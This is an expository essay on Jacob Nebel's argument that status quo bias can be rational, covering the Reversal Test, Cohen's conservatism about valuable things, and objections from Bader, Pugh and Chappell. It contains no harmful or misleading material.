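# Jacob M. Nebel on Status Quo Bias and Conservatism about Value

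## What is status quo bias, and what would make it irrational?

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer the way things are because they are that way. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, and many of them regard it as a failure of rationality. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Jacob M. Nebel (2015) asked whether having the bias counts against people's preferences, rather than why they have it. He argued that in some cases the bias is fully rational.

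### New Coke and the great-uncle's portfolio

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic drink with New Coke, a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. American customers reacted badly. In Nebel's telling, they objected to losing the old drink, not to the new taste. The company soon brought the old drink back as Coca-Cola Classic. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) called the switch the greatest marketing error of recent decades and reported that Classic was outselling New Coke by three to one.

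A marketing disaster has many causes, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to isolate status quo bias. They gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions in several versions, and no student saw more than one version of the same decision. In one problem, the student has an inheritance from a great-uncle and must choose among four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a large sum of money and all four options are new. In the status quo version, it is a portfolio with a significant portion already invested in one of the four options, and the student decides whether to leave the portfolio as it is. Students who saw this version were also told that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

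| Investment | Share choosing it as the status quo | Share choosing it under neutral framing | Share choosing it as an alternative to the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every option was chosen most often when it was the status quo. The groups were small (only 19 students started with municipal bonds), and in this problem only municipal bonds did clearly significantly better as the status quo than as an alternative. Other problems showed larger effects. When students chose the colour of a new car, 53% took red if red was the status quo, 22% under neutral framing and 15% if some other colour was the status quo. Pooling all the problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option's share as the status quo is about 0.17 plus 0.83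 times its neutral share. An option that half of people would choose under neutral framing thus rises to about 59% when it is the status quo.

They found something similar outside the classroom. Among Harvard employees who joined a health plan in 1986, 9.8% picked the university's long-standing Blue Cross Blue Shield plan, compared with 31% of all other enrollees. Fewer than 4% of enrollees changed plans the following year.

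The experimental results have mostly replicated. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the problems in two preregistered experiments, each with a little over 300 American participants. Participants again showed the bias in the investment problem, a choice among college jobs and a choice about a road-safety budget, but there was weak or no evidence of it in the choice of car colour. Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing the colour costs the buyer almost nothing and has no unexpected consequences, while in the other problems people could still imagine hidden costs and risks. They could not test that explanation with their data, but it will matter for Nebel's argument.

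### "Because", but not "merely because"

Nebel defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo, whether or not that preference is irrational. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count the preference as status quo bias only if it is inappropriate or irrational. Nebel stipulates a neutral definition because, under theirs, it would make no sense to ask whether the bias is ever rational.

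To have status quo bias, a person must prefer an outcome because it is the status quo, meaning that this fact, or her belief in it, at least partly causes or explains her preference. She need not be aware of this. Other beliefs may move her too, so long as their content depends on the outcome's being the status quo or is close to the claim that it is. Nebel suggests that it is good evidence of the bias if her preference would disappear once she learned that the outcome was not the status quo. Someone who likes her job for its short commute, and would choose the same job from several offers, does not have the bias.

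Nebel distinguishes what moves a person from what counts in favour of her preference. He argues that there is sometimes a reason to prefer an outcome which exists only while that outcome is the status quo. This reason is deeper than the mere fact that the outcome is the status quo, and he does not argue that this fact alone counts in the outcome's favour.

A critic might answer that economists are concerned with something narrower, preferring the status quo *merely* because it is the status quo. Nebel doubts this for three reasons. First, psychologists and economists try to explain the bias by further motives, such as an aversion to losses, which would be odd if an option's being the status quo had to be the only motive. Second, the experiments compare choices across framings, and nothing in them suggests that a student who keeps the great-uncle's bonds has only one feature of the bonds in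 mind. Third, critics' arguments that the bias is irrational do not depend on the word "merely".

This is a persuasive reading of the experimental literature. It also makes Nebel's thesis easier to defend, because a critic can reply that she never meant to attack preferences based on some deeper reason. Nebel treats that reply as a dispute about terminology. He adds in a note that even the narrower disposition might sometimes be rational, but leaves the question open.

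### The Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to identify irrational cases of status quo bias. Their example is a safe, affordable technology that would raise human intelligence. Many people think the consequences would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to lower human intelligence by some safe method. Nearly all of them would say no. They are then committed to the view that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a point from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.

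That would be quite a coincidence, because if a quantity can take a wide range of values, only a few of them will be local optima, and there is no obvious reason why the actual value should be among them. So the burden of proof falls on the person who opposes both changes. If she can explain neither why the present level is best nor why people should stay there anyway, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias. Nebel stresses that the test gives fallible evidence of irrationality. It does not define the bias, and failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the bias.

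There are respectable ways to pass. Nebel lists these:

- **Transition costs.** The metric system may be better than American units, but switching would be very expensive.
- **Uncertainty.** A satisfied owner of Apple computers who has never used a PC has some reason to stay with what she knows.
- **Deliberation costs.** A cyclist who always takes the same route may miss a nicer one, but she saves herself the trouble of deciding every morning.

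Bostrom and Ord add an evolutionary argument. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably near an optimum, because natural selection would have eliminated worse ratios. They deny that the same is true of intelligence, because a larger brain needs more energy, which was a disadvantage in the Pleistocene but no longer matters now that food is plentiful.

Transition costs are the easiest defence to abuse, and Bostrom and Ord devised a second thought experiment partly to deal with them. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a gene therapy that raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. It seems absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. But then, Bostrom and Ord argue, the higher level of intelligence would also have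 been worth having if there had never been any poison.

Critics of status quo bias usually give no weight to the fact that a thing exists or has existed for a long time, that people have sunk money into it, that losses feel worse than equal gains feel good, that doing nothing seems more innocent than acting, or simply that the thing is the status quo. Nebel cites the philosopher Thomas Kelly as a dissenter on sunk costs. Nebel himself will dispute whether a thing's existence is irrelevant.

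Steve Clarke (2016) criticizes the reversal test in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*. He argues that Bostrom and Ord should modify their characterization of the test and say more clearly what burden of proof it imposes. He also thinks that they miss one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

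Clarke's worry about the range of the Reversal Test is also relevant to Nebel's description, because Nebel widens the test. Bostrom and Ord apply it to judgments that a change would have bad consequences overall, whereas Nebel applies it to preferences of any kind. But the argument about local optima requires a quantity that varies by degrees and a claim that its present value is best. A car's colour has no opposite direction in which to move, and a woman who would rather keep her own mug than swap it is not claiming that her mug is the best one. The test suits the road-safety budget well enough, but it is hard to apply to the car colours or the college jobs, which are among the choices researchers have used to look for the bias.

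### Could better information remove the bias?

Calling a preference irrational requires a view of what makes preferences rational. Nebel follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in distinguishing two kinds of view. On an *objective theory*, reasons for a preference come from features of the things preferred. For example, what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it. On a *subjective theory*, reasons for a preference come only from other preferences. Someone who wants to be healthy, for instance, has a reason to want to exercise if wanting to would help her become healthy. Subjectivists therefore hold that no preference is irrational simply because of what it is for. David Hume likewise claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

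Subjective theories are important in economics, and economists also tend to call status quo bias irrational. Nebel argues that these positions conflict. But most subjectivists place some limits on rational preference, and he examines two: a preference should not be uninformed or arbitrary.

The demand for information usually takes the form of an idealization, in which the preferences that count are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, thought clearly and chose effective means to her ends. Some cases of status quo bias would disappear under these conditions. For example, people stay in poor jobs partly because they do not know what other jobs are available. But Nebel denies that ignorance explains all the cases, and cites Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who saw no obvious difference between their students' knowledge of the status quo and their knowledge of the alternatives.

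The evidence is more mixed than Nebel suggests. Samuelson and Zeckhauser grant that a student might keep the existing safety budget on the assumption that somebody had chosen it for good reason. Xiao and colleagues found little sign of the bias in the car colour problem, which leaves the least room for such guesses. But when Samuelson and Zeckhauser reworded several problems, including the one about car colours, to play down any cost of switching, the answers barely changed. Full information would probably shrink the bias by more than Nebel allows. His argument that the bias as such is not a product of ignorance still survives, because it requires only that some people could know all the facts and still prefer what they have.

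A subjectivist could try to ensure that the idealized chooser doesn't favour the status quo by stipulating that she doesn't know which option it is. Nebel compares this to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents. Rawls recognized that withholding this knowledge depends on the substantive moral claim that talents are morally irrelevant. Withholding knowledge of the status quo likewise assumes that the status quo is irrelevant to rational preference, which is the point in dispute.

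The stipulation also doesn't explain why the bias would be irrational. Suppose someone drinks too much coffee, and would want less if she knew the facts and pursued her ends sensibly. Her desire then breaks a general rule, which explains what is wrong with it. Merely stipulating that ideal people don't drink coffee would not explain this.

### Is the preference arbitrary?

A more natural charge is that status quo bias is arbitrary. If an experimenter picks red at random as the car's existing colour, why should anyone come to favour red? Nebel acknowledges the question's appeal and asks what a subjectivist can mean by "arbitrary".

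Nebel starts from Parfit's case of Future Tuesday Indifference. A man cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose several hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that pain then will hurt just as much. Most people find this preference irrational, and a subjectivist might object that it distinguishes arbitrarily between days of the week. But Parfit holds that a preference between two things is arbitrary when no facts about them count in its favour. Such facts are objective reasons, which subjectivists don't believe exist.

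She needs some other standard, and Nebel considers one based on David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others and mark real divisions in the world. Green is a fairly natural property. In Nebel's version of "grue", a thing is grue if it is green and observed before the year 3000, or blue and observed after it, which makes grue an artificial grouping. Wanting to collect grue emeralds may be arbitrary because grue is so unnatural, and being on a Tuesday may be an unnatural property too.

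A preference can be arbitrary even when it is based on a natural property. For example, Negative Nancy's greatest aim in life is to count negatively charged particles. She has no false beliefs about them and does not find the counting pleasant or soothing. Negative charge is about as natural as a property can be, yet her aim looks just as arbitrary as indifference to Tuesdays.

The subjectivist may instead claim that drawing an unnatural line is *sufficient* to make a preference arbitrary, even if it is not necessary. She must then show that "currently obtaining" is an unnatural property, and Nebel thinks she cannot. Even if the passage of time is an illusion and "now" only refers to the time of the thought, as "here" refers to its place, "now" is no more unnatural than "I". A rule that rejected preferences based on "now" would also reject a person's preference for what is better for *her*,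 which few people want to call irrational.

Maybe status quo bias is irrational because of how the status quo came about. Nebel supposes that the first legislators who chose a side of the road might as well have flipped a coin. In his case Traffic Genie, a genie offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right with no transition costs. The signs would reverse, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament should not still prefer the left just because it is the status quo.

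Nebel disputes the subjectivist's explanation of that answer, but not the answer itself. If the legislators had acted on a superstition about left-handed people that nobody now shares, they would have had a motive, but preferring the left today would be no more rational. Inferring that there is no reason for a practice now because there was no motive for it then commits the genetic fallacy, which is to judge a practice by its origin. He concludes that the preference seems arbitrary because nothing about driving on the left counts in its favor, which is an objective theorist's complaint.

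This argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete its list of candidates is. A subjectivist might propose that a preference is arbitrary when it is unconnected to anything else the person cares about. Nancy's preference would then be arbitrary, and perhaps the man's preference about Tuesdays would be too. But the wish to avoid pain doesn't need support from other wishes either, and a standard that counted it as arbitrary would be worse than having no standard.

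### What if the subjectivist accepts the result?

A subjectivist could agree. Sharon Street, whom Nebel cites, has defended even Future Tuesday Indifference, and a reviewer of his paper pointed out that some subjectivists would not call Nancy's aim irrational. Nebel answers that a view this permissive also permits favoring the status quo. An agent might feel soothed by things staying as they are, or value continuity because her ancestors did. His answer is correct, but it means that a subjectivist like Street can accept his conclusion without changing her view. The conclusion has force only against people who want both to be subjectivists and to condemn the bias, as many economists do.

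A subjectivist can also still criticize more than one might expect. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap; about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord do not call this irrational, since the students may just have grown attached to their gifts. They instead criticize the mistaken judgment that an outcome is better because it is the status quo. A subjectivist can object to that judgment as readily as anyone when it rests on a false forecast of what a change would bring.

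She can also fault some of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students. Those who noticed the framing said that it should not make much difference. If it influenced them anyway, their choices went against a standard they accepted, and they might have chosen differently had they thought clearly. However, this criticism applies only to people who disown the bias, not to someone who knows that she favours existing things and is content to do so.

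Subjectivists often also require preferences to be consistent, and someone who prefers bonds when they hold bonds but shares when they hold shares may seem to violate this requirement. Nebel addresses this issue separately, using the idea of preferences that vary with a person's starting point.

On a subjectivist view, the defender of the status quo, like Nancy, may prefer existing things, but a neighbour who would trade them all tomorrow overlooks no reason to keep them. Nebel wants to say that the preference can respond to a real reason. This requires an objective theory, which he takes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value.

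## Can a reason to preserve valuable things make the bias rational?

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) described the conservative attitude as a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable. Nebel gives the name Conservatism to the principle behind this attitude, that there is reason to preserve valuable things. His examples include the *Mona Lisa*, the culture of the Byzantine Empire, the University of Oxford and a woman called Jane Doe from Boise. Someone who would give up any of these for something slightly better of the same kind cares only about the value, not about the thing that has it. The reason to preserve does not depend on anyone's desires, though other reasons can outweigh it and conservatives can disagree about its strength.

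In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and destroy his wealth, and later gives him ten new children and twice as many animals as he had before. Nebel suggests that, in one important respect, Job should not prefer how things turned out. Job had reason to want his first children to live, and new children do not make up for their deaths.

This is very persuasive about children, but few readers care about the livestock. A father's love could explain the whole reaction without any general principle about valuable things. Nebel acknowledges that the case involves love and uses it as an analogy. He compares the right attitude toward a valuable thing, even one we have no personal connection with, to a parent's attitude toward a particular child. He offers little to persuade a reader who rejects this analogy, and he says outright that he has neither given a new argument for Conservatism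 nor defended it from objections. He claims that if this independently plausible principle is true, status quo bias is sometimes fully rational.

If we have reason to preserve a valuable thing, such as a painting or a university, then plausibly we also have reason to prefer states of affairs in which it survives, and the status quo is often one of these. This reason comes from the thing itself rather than from the mere fact that a state of affairs is the status quo, though we would have no such reason if the thing did not exist.

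Conservatism does not support every preference for the status quo. Sometimes leaving things alone destroys something valuable, and sometimes the status quo contains little worth keeping. Nebel doubts that the principle justifies even the people who rejected New Coke, since the old drink was not valuable for its own sake, though he grants that some may have seen it as part of their culture. The same doubt applies to municipal bonds, health plans and car colours. So researchers have mostly measured the bias in cases that his defence does not cover. He accepts this because he set out to defend the bias in some cases, not most.

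### An answer to the Reversal Test

Nebel offers another defense to the person who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence but cannot appeal to transition costs or uncertainty. Either change might degrade or destroy something valuable that now exists, such as our ways of life or our culture's conception of itself, and that gives her some reason to oppose each. She need not claim that the present level of intelligence is the best one, so she avoids the coincidence that made Bostrom and Ord suspicious. The benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh the loss, so Nebel calls the rescue partial.

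This answer is too easy to give, because almost any change ends some practice that somebody can call valuable. If the test is to remain useful, anyone who gives this answer should have to name the thing at risk, show that the change would damage it, and say roughly how much the loss would matter. In the case of intelligence, the damage is hard to show. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, note that average IQ scores have risen steadily over the past few generations, and they see nothing to regret in this.

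### Is Conservatism itself a product of the bias?

Cohen denied that the Reversal Test applies to his view. He pointed to a paragraph in which Bostrom and Ord ask only whether the long-term consequences of enhancement would be good on balance. Cohen granted that replacing an old thing can produce more value, but said that conservatives sacrifice value to avoid sacrificing the things that have it. The test is meant to detect mistaken judgments about which outcome is better, so it seems not to apply to someone who makes no such judgment.

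Pugh and colleagues were not wholly persuaded. They thought the conservative bias looked suspiciously like status quo bias, and Nebel agrees. Their suspicion is stronger about things that supposedly matter simply as particular valuable things than about things that matter through a personal relationship, like a bride's wedding dress.

Restating the principle in terms of reasons does not remove the suspicion. If people generally dislike losses more than they like equal gains, they will feel that an old statue has a special claim on them whether or not it does. We would therefore expect people to have the intuitions that support Conservatism even if Conservatism were false. Nebel shows that the principle would justify the bias, but he would need an independent argument for the principle to show that the bias does not explain the principle's appeal.

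Pugh and colleagues also suggest that the intuition partly reflects our shared history with a thing. Suppose Michelangelo could make a more beautiful *Eve*, but only by destroying his *David* and reusing its material. Many people would keep the *David*. Now suppose that he has just finished the *Eve* and immediately has an idea for something better still, which would require destroying it. The case for letting him go ahead seems much stronger, even though the *Eve* also already exists. They conclude that a shared history with a thing usually gives us stronger reasons to preserve it than its existence alone does. If so, we have only a weak reason to preserve something that has just become part of the status quo.

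Their conclusions about enhancement are moderate. Cohen's view gives opponents of enhancement an argument that needs neither religion nor the idea that unnatural things are wrong. Human nature would matter because it is the nature that exists, even though blind evolution produced it. But Pugh and colleagues deny that this supports a sweeping objection:

- Social justice, or the need to prevent human extinction, can outweigh the reason to keep human nature as it is.
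- Some enhancements preserve valuable things. Their examples are drugs that extend healthy life and drugs that help a couple to stay in love.
- Improving a thing need not mean replacing it. All Souls College in Oxford survived the installation of plumbing and electricity with its identity intact, but a glass tower in the main quad would be another matter.

This leaves a reason to be wary of sudden and radical enhancements, and a reason to regret what is lost even when a change is justified. They call the acceptable changes "organic" but admit that this notion is still unclear.

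### Lifebuoy

Nebel agrees with Cohen that a reason to preserve a thing is not simply a reason to promote value, but he thinks such a reason can still affect how good an outcome is. He follows the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argues that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better.

In Nebel's case Lifebuoy, two strangers are drowning. A man can save them both by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who will then drown. If we consider only the deaths, the outcome seems better if he takes it. But he would be killing his mother, to whom he has special obligations. Nebel finds it plausible that the world in which the man lets the strangers die is better, all things considered, because he acts rightly. Readers who doubt that rightness matters this much can adjust the case until the other considerations nearly balance, so that rightness only has to decide between nearly equal outcomes. By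 the same reasoning, the status quo may be better because someone acts rightly in preserving a valuable thing.

Some consequentialists will object that this is circular. They hold that an act is right because its outcome is good, so they cannot also explain the outcome's goodness by the act's rightness. Nebel replies that these consequentialists are unlikely to accept Conservatism in the first place.

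A more serious limitation seems to be that the extra value in Lifebuoy comes from someone doing what he has reason to do. If a landslide happens to miss an ancient temple, nobody has preserved the temple, so the argument does not show that the outcome has this extra value. To defend a preference for the temple's survival, Nebel must rely instead on the simpler claim that a reason to preserve a thing is also a reason to prefer that it survive.

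### Can preferences change with the starting point?

Conservatism seems to permit inconsistent preferences. Someone may prefer statue x to statue y when only x exists, and y to x when only y exists, but nobody can rationally prefer each to the other. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman avoid the contradiction by indexing preferences to a reference point. In their model, a person has a separate preference ordering for each starting point, so she can prefer x when she starts from x and y when she starts from y without ever having both preferences at once.

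The model describes how people choose and leaves open whether they should choose this way. Nebel argues that doing so is sometimes reasonable, because the reason to preserve a valuable thing exists only when the thing does. The question also matters for policy because, according to *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, how a change in people's reference points affects their welfare depends partly on whether reference dependence is a bias or a normative preference.

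The philosopher Dale Dorsey distrusts such preferences because they resemble sour grapes. In his case The Painter, Erin wants to be a great dancer and spends years trying. After many rejections she turns to painting and changes her preferences to avoid further frustration. She succeeds, and now prefers the life of a great painter to that of a great dancer. Dorsey denies that this new preference makes the painter's life better for her, appealing to a principle called Independence: whether one life would be better for a person than another does not depend on which is more likely to occur.

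Nebel thinks Independence is too strong. He argues that the metric system would be worse for the United States partly because the country already uses another system. Dorsey could reply that the burdens of switching are part of the outcome, so this example may not refute him. In a better example, Nebel asks whether he would be better off as a great basketball player or as a decent philosopher. The athlete would care more about sport and less about philosophy than Nebel does. It is strange to judge which life is better for Nebel from a point of view that ignores everything he cares about.

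Nebel can reject Independence without approving of every adaptation. The economist Amartya Sen worried about dominated housewives who adjust their desires to their situation. On an objective theory, the nature of domination gives such a woman reason not to want it. If she prefers it anyway, her preference is irrational and does not determine what is good for her.

Erin's case is less clear. Her new preference spares her frustration, which is a reason to want to have it but does not show that painting is better than dancing. She has some conservative reason to keep painting, since giving it up might destroy her conception of herself as a painter, but Nebel thinks this reason may be very weak. If she learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all, she might have more reason to go back to dancing.

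### The status quo as a baseline

Nebel also sketches a more general defence of starting points. Most people assume that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Temkin doubts this. Suppose a very long life includes two years of excruciating torture. An equally long life with four years of slightly milder torture seems worse, and one with eight years of slightly milder torture still seems worse than that. If we keep making the suffering longer and slightly milder, we reach a life with a very long period of discomfort no worse than an extra mosquito bite every month. This last life seems better than the first, even though each life in the sequence seems worse than the one before it.

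If Temkin is right, every option might be worse than some alternative. Nebel suggests that we could still decide by comparing each option with the status quo. For example, a hiring committee could choose the applicant who most improves on leaving the post empty, even if another applicant is better in a direct comparison. This method would make the status quo important to practical reasoning without favouring it, since the committee would use the vacancy as a baseline but still prefer to fill it.

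Nebel has since undermined the case for this proposal in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2018). The paper describes a series of lives from A to Z. Life A has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. Each later life has half as many years of pleasure, which is slightly more intense, and twice as many years of pain, which is slightly less intense. Life Z has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. People who share Temkin's intuitions should find each life worse than the one before, but should also think that A is bad and Z is good. Yet anything worse than a bad thing is itself bad, so if A is bad, every later life is bad too, including Z.

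This argument does not assume transitivity. Anyone who keeps all of these intuitions must deny that things worse than bad things are bad, or hold that nothing is good or bad. Nebel rejects both options and concludes that the arguments against transitivity fail. He tentatively compares these arguments to the paradox of the heap, in which many small, apparently harmless steps lead to an absurd conclusion.

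He also considers whether his earlier idea of value relative to a reference point could help, since we might judge different pairs of lives from different starting points. He finds that it does not, because the intuitions still conflict when someone chooses which of these lives to give to a person who does not yet exist, a choice with only one neutral starting point.

Other philosophers also resist Temkin's case against transitivity. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that "better than" can be transitive even if an outcome's value depends on the alternatives. Shelly Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees that Temkin's value judgments conflict with transitivity, but most of the examples do not incline him to give it up, though one involving infinity troubles him. If "better than" is transitive, we can rank the options directly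 and don't need a baseline. Nebel's argument from Conservatism doesn't rely on Temkin's view, so these objections don't affect it.

### Bader's objection in numbers

Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection of Cohen's papers, takes Cohen to mean that an existing thing x has some extra value, Δ(x), beyond the value it bears. On this reading, we should replace x with y only if y's value exceeds x's by more than Δ(x). Suppose x, y and z bear values of 10, 12 and 14, only one of them can exist at a time, and whichever exists gets an extra 3.

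| What exists now | x counts as | y counts as | z counts as | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 13 | 12 | 14 | Move to z |
| y | 10 | 15 | 14 | Stay with y |
| z | 10 | 12 | 17 | Stay with z |

Someone who starts with x should move to z, not y. But if she wrongly moves to y, she should then stay there. Bader finds this strange, because the person made a mistake and yet has nothing to correct.

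Her preferences depend on history, but they are coherent, because at any given time she has one consistent ranking. Pugh and colleagues similarly argue that reasons of this kind are relative to a time, so it is not inconsistent to have a reason to keep y that did not exist earlier. She accepts a trade only if it adds more than 3 to the value borne, so no series of trades can bring her back to where she began. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) proves a more general result for economics, that under certain conditions preferences that adapt to a person's situation do not produce cycles of improvements. She can also still admit that she should have chosen z. Her error leaves her with 12 when she could have had 14, and her own principle gives her a reason not to recover the difference.

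Bader has a related worry about her attitudes. Before the switch from x to y, she should regret the prospect, since she would lose 13 and gain 12. Afterwards y counts as 15, so it seems she should be glad. But such reversals can be reasonable, as in Robert Adams's example of Helen Keller, which Nebel discusses. Before Keller became deaf and blind, people had reason to hope for her sake that she would be spared. Given the life she went on to lead, it may be reasonable not to wish she had been.

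The reversal may also take time. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, holds that our loyalty does not shift immediately to a replacement. If y gains its extra 3 only gradually, then it counts as 12 just after the mistake, and she should go on to z.

The fixed extra weight of 3 is an assumption, and Bader asks how the extra weight, Δ(x), depends on the value of x. Suppose we can save either a painting worth 20 or five sketches worth 3 each. If every existing thing gets an extra 3, the painting counts as 23 and the sketches as 30, so we should save the sketches. If Δ(x) instead rises steeply enough with value, a conservative will save a few great things over many lesser ones with more total value. Cohen's principle does not settle whether the extra weight should be fixed or rise with value.

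Bader's deepest criticism is that giving existing things extra value fails to capture Cohen's idea, which is that the things themselves matter and not only the value in them. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we should respect. This criticism applies less to Nebel's argument, because Nebel denies that reasons to preserve are just reasons to promote value. But the choice among x, y and z can arise for him too if gains in value can outweigh the reason to preserve.

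### Existing bad things

Bader asks whether existing bad things deserve extra hostility if existing good things deserve extra protection. If they did, a series of apparent improvements could make things worse. Suppose that x, y and z have values of −10, −12 and −14, and that whichever exists counts as 3 worse. Then x counts as −13, so replacing it with y looks like an improvement. Once y exists, it counts as −15, so replacing it with z also looks like an improvement, although z is worse than both x and y.

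A conservative should therefore deny the symmetry, but she then has to explain why the bias applies only to good things. One possible explanation is that we cherish particular things, whereas someone who hates a disease wants there to be less disease and gains nothing from exchanging it for a worse one. Nebel says in his later paper that we have no reason to preserve the Nazi Party, because it is not worth caring about for its own sake. This explains why we shouldn't protect it, without implying that we should prefer something even worse.

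Many states of affairs contain both good and bad things, such as Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both the pyramids and slavery. Pugh and colleagues report that Cohen thought justice always trumps the conservative bias. Nebel says only that injustice and harm matter more than preservation in most cases, and that doing what we ought to do may leave us with reasons for regret. He also warns that people may give Conservatism too much weight and use it to rationalize their attachment to the status quo, especially where the status quo perpetuates injustice. But he doesn't explain how to tell how much weight is too much, which makes the warning hard to follow.

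## Why preserve a thing that could be replaced by something as good?

Nebel's defence of status quo bias takes Conservatism as a premise, so it is only as strong as the case for that principle. Cohen made that case in an essay that, according to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, he wrote in response to a proposal that All Souls, his Oxford college, accept outside funding. At a late stage he replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college because he feared readers would mock him for defending his own elite institution. Otsuka restored the original after Cohen's death, remarking that this preserved a thing of value.

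### Cohen's three grounds

Cohen gives three grounds for keeping what we have. The first is *particular value*, which we find in a thing when we value it as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for the value it contains. The second is *personal value*, which comes from a thing's special relation to someone. Cohen was attached to his pencil eraser, for example, though it was not especially valuable. The third is *accepting the given*, the idea that we should not shape everything to our own aims.

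Cohen set this third idea aside as too deep for his essay, though he called an attitude of universal mastery over everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism* (2019), thinks it is the basis of the other two. If we treated everything as open to alteration, he argues, we would have nothing to affirm outside our own will, and then no reason to want one thing rather than another. (Nebel uses the name "existential conservatism" for a different view.)

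Most of Cohen's essay is about particular value. He starts by claiming that a thing with intrinsic value is worth cherishing. If we cherish a thing, we see reason to regret its destruction as such. A person who cares only about value has no such reason. She would regret the loss of a Tintoretto because it left the world with less beauty, but if a slightly better Picasso replaced it, she would have lost nothing she cares about. She treats the Tintoretto as a mere container of beauty, although it is valuable in itself. Cohen concludes that we are right to be biased in favour of existing valuable things.

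### Do only the things we are attached to call for cherishing?

Richard Yetter Chappell (2008), in *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, found this argument attractive but wondered whether a thing's existence alone gives us reason to cherish it. At a workshop with Cohen, another participant had pointed out that nobody feels drawn to cherish particular things too distant to have any contact with us. If God told us that he had replaced some of them with better ones, we would feel no regret. Perhaps, then, we have reason to cherish only things with some connection to us.

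Chappell also gave an opposing case, in which we could use radiation to make more interesting the organisms in an Antarctic lake that has been frozen over for millennia. Doing so seems repugnant, even though we have had no connection with the lake. He suggested that our interference might itself create one, since it seems less bad for God to change the lake before anybody has discovered it.

He also distinguished passing something up from giving it up. Someone choosing in advance between the Tintoretto and the Picasso may happily take the Picasso, but once she has the Tintoretto, it is hard to part with. That matches experience, but because the example is about an owner, it gives little support to the claim that a stranger who will never see the painting has the same reason to keep it.

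Chappell's later paper *Value Receptacles* (2015) raises a more serious difficulty for Cohen. Chappell imagines Connie, a consequentialist with two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. The total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that this is perverse, because Connie's only ultimate desire is for the greatest total welfare and she treats each victim as a replaceable means to it. But he denies that a utilitarian must think like Connie. A utilitarian could instead want each person's welfare separately and equally. She would then be torn rather than indifferent, and whichever victim she saved, she would regret the other's death for that person's sake.

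In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) quotes Seth Lazar, who suspects that Connie is a straw man. Total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, so it is hard to see how anyone could value the total for itself and the parts only as means. *Value Receptacles* contains an answer. Someone who wants a foot massage may not care which foot gets it, if both would feel equally pleasant. Pleasure in her left foot would be part of what she wants, but she does not want it in particular.

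If Chappell is right, Cohen's argument has a gap. A person can value the Tintoretto for itself, regret its destruction as such, and still think that she should exchange it for the Picasso. Her regret shows that she is not treating the painting as a mere container for value, but it does not commit her to a bias in favour of what exists. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, makes a similar point with an example adapted from Samuel Scheffler. Jill is a painter who cares about making new works, not about maximizing artistic value in the world. She might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill is therefore not a conservative, even though she cares about paintings rather than value.

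### Four problems for existential conservatism

Nebel also agrees with Cohen that we should not care about valuable things only for the sake of their value, but he denies that this is enough to justify preserving a thing that could be replaced by something as good. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and value it for that reason. You lose it while acquiring another of her dresses, which is equally valuable in the same way. It is not obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful.

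Nebel calls Cohen's principle *existential conservatism* and applies it to every existing thing with noninstrumental value, meaning value that doesn't depend on the thing's consequences. Cohen wrote about intrinsic value, but Nebel also wants the principle to cover things like Princess Diana's dress, which is valuable because of its connection with her.

His first complaint is that the principle doesn't explain regret. If we care about promoting value, we have an obvious reason to regret a loss of value, but it is unclear why we should also regret the loss of the thing that had it. Cohen could reply that his principle is basic and needs no explanation, though that reply is less attractive if the principle has counterexamples.

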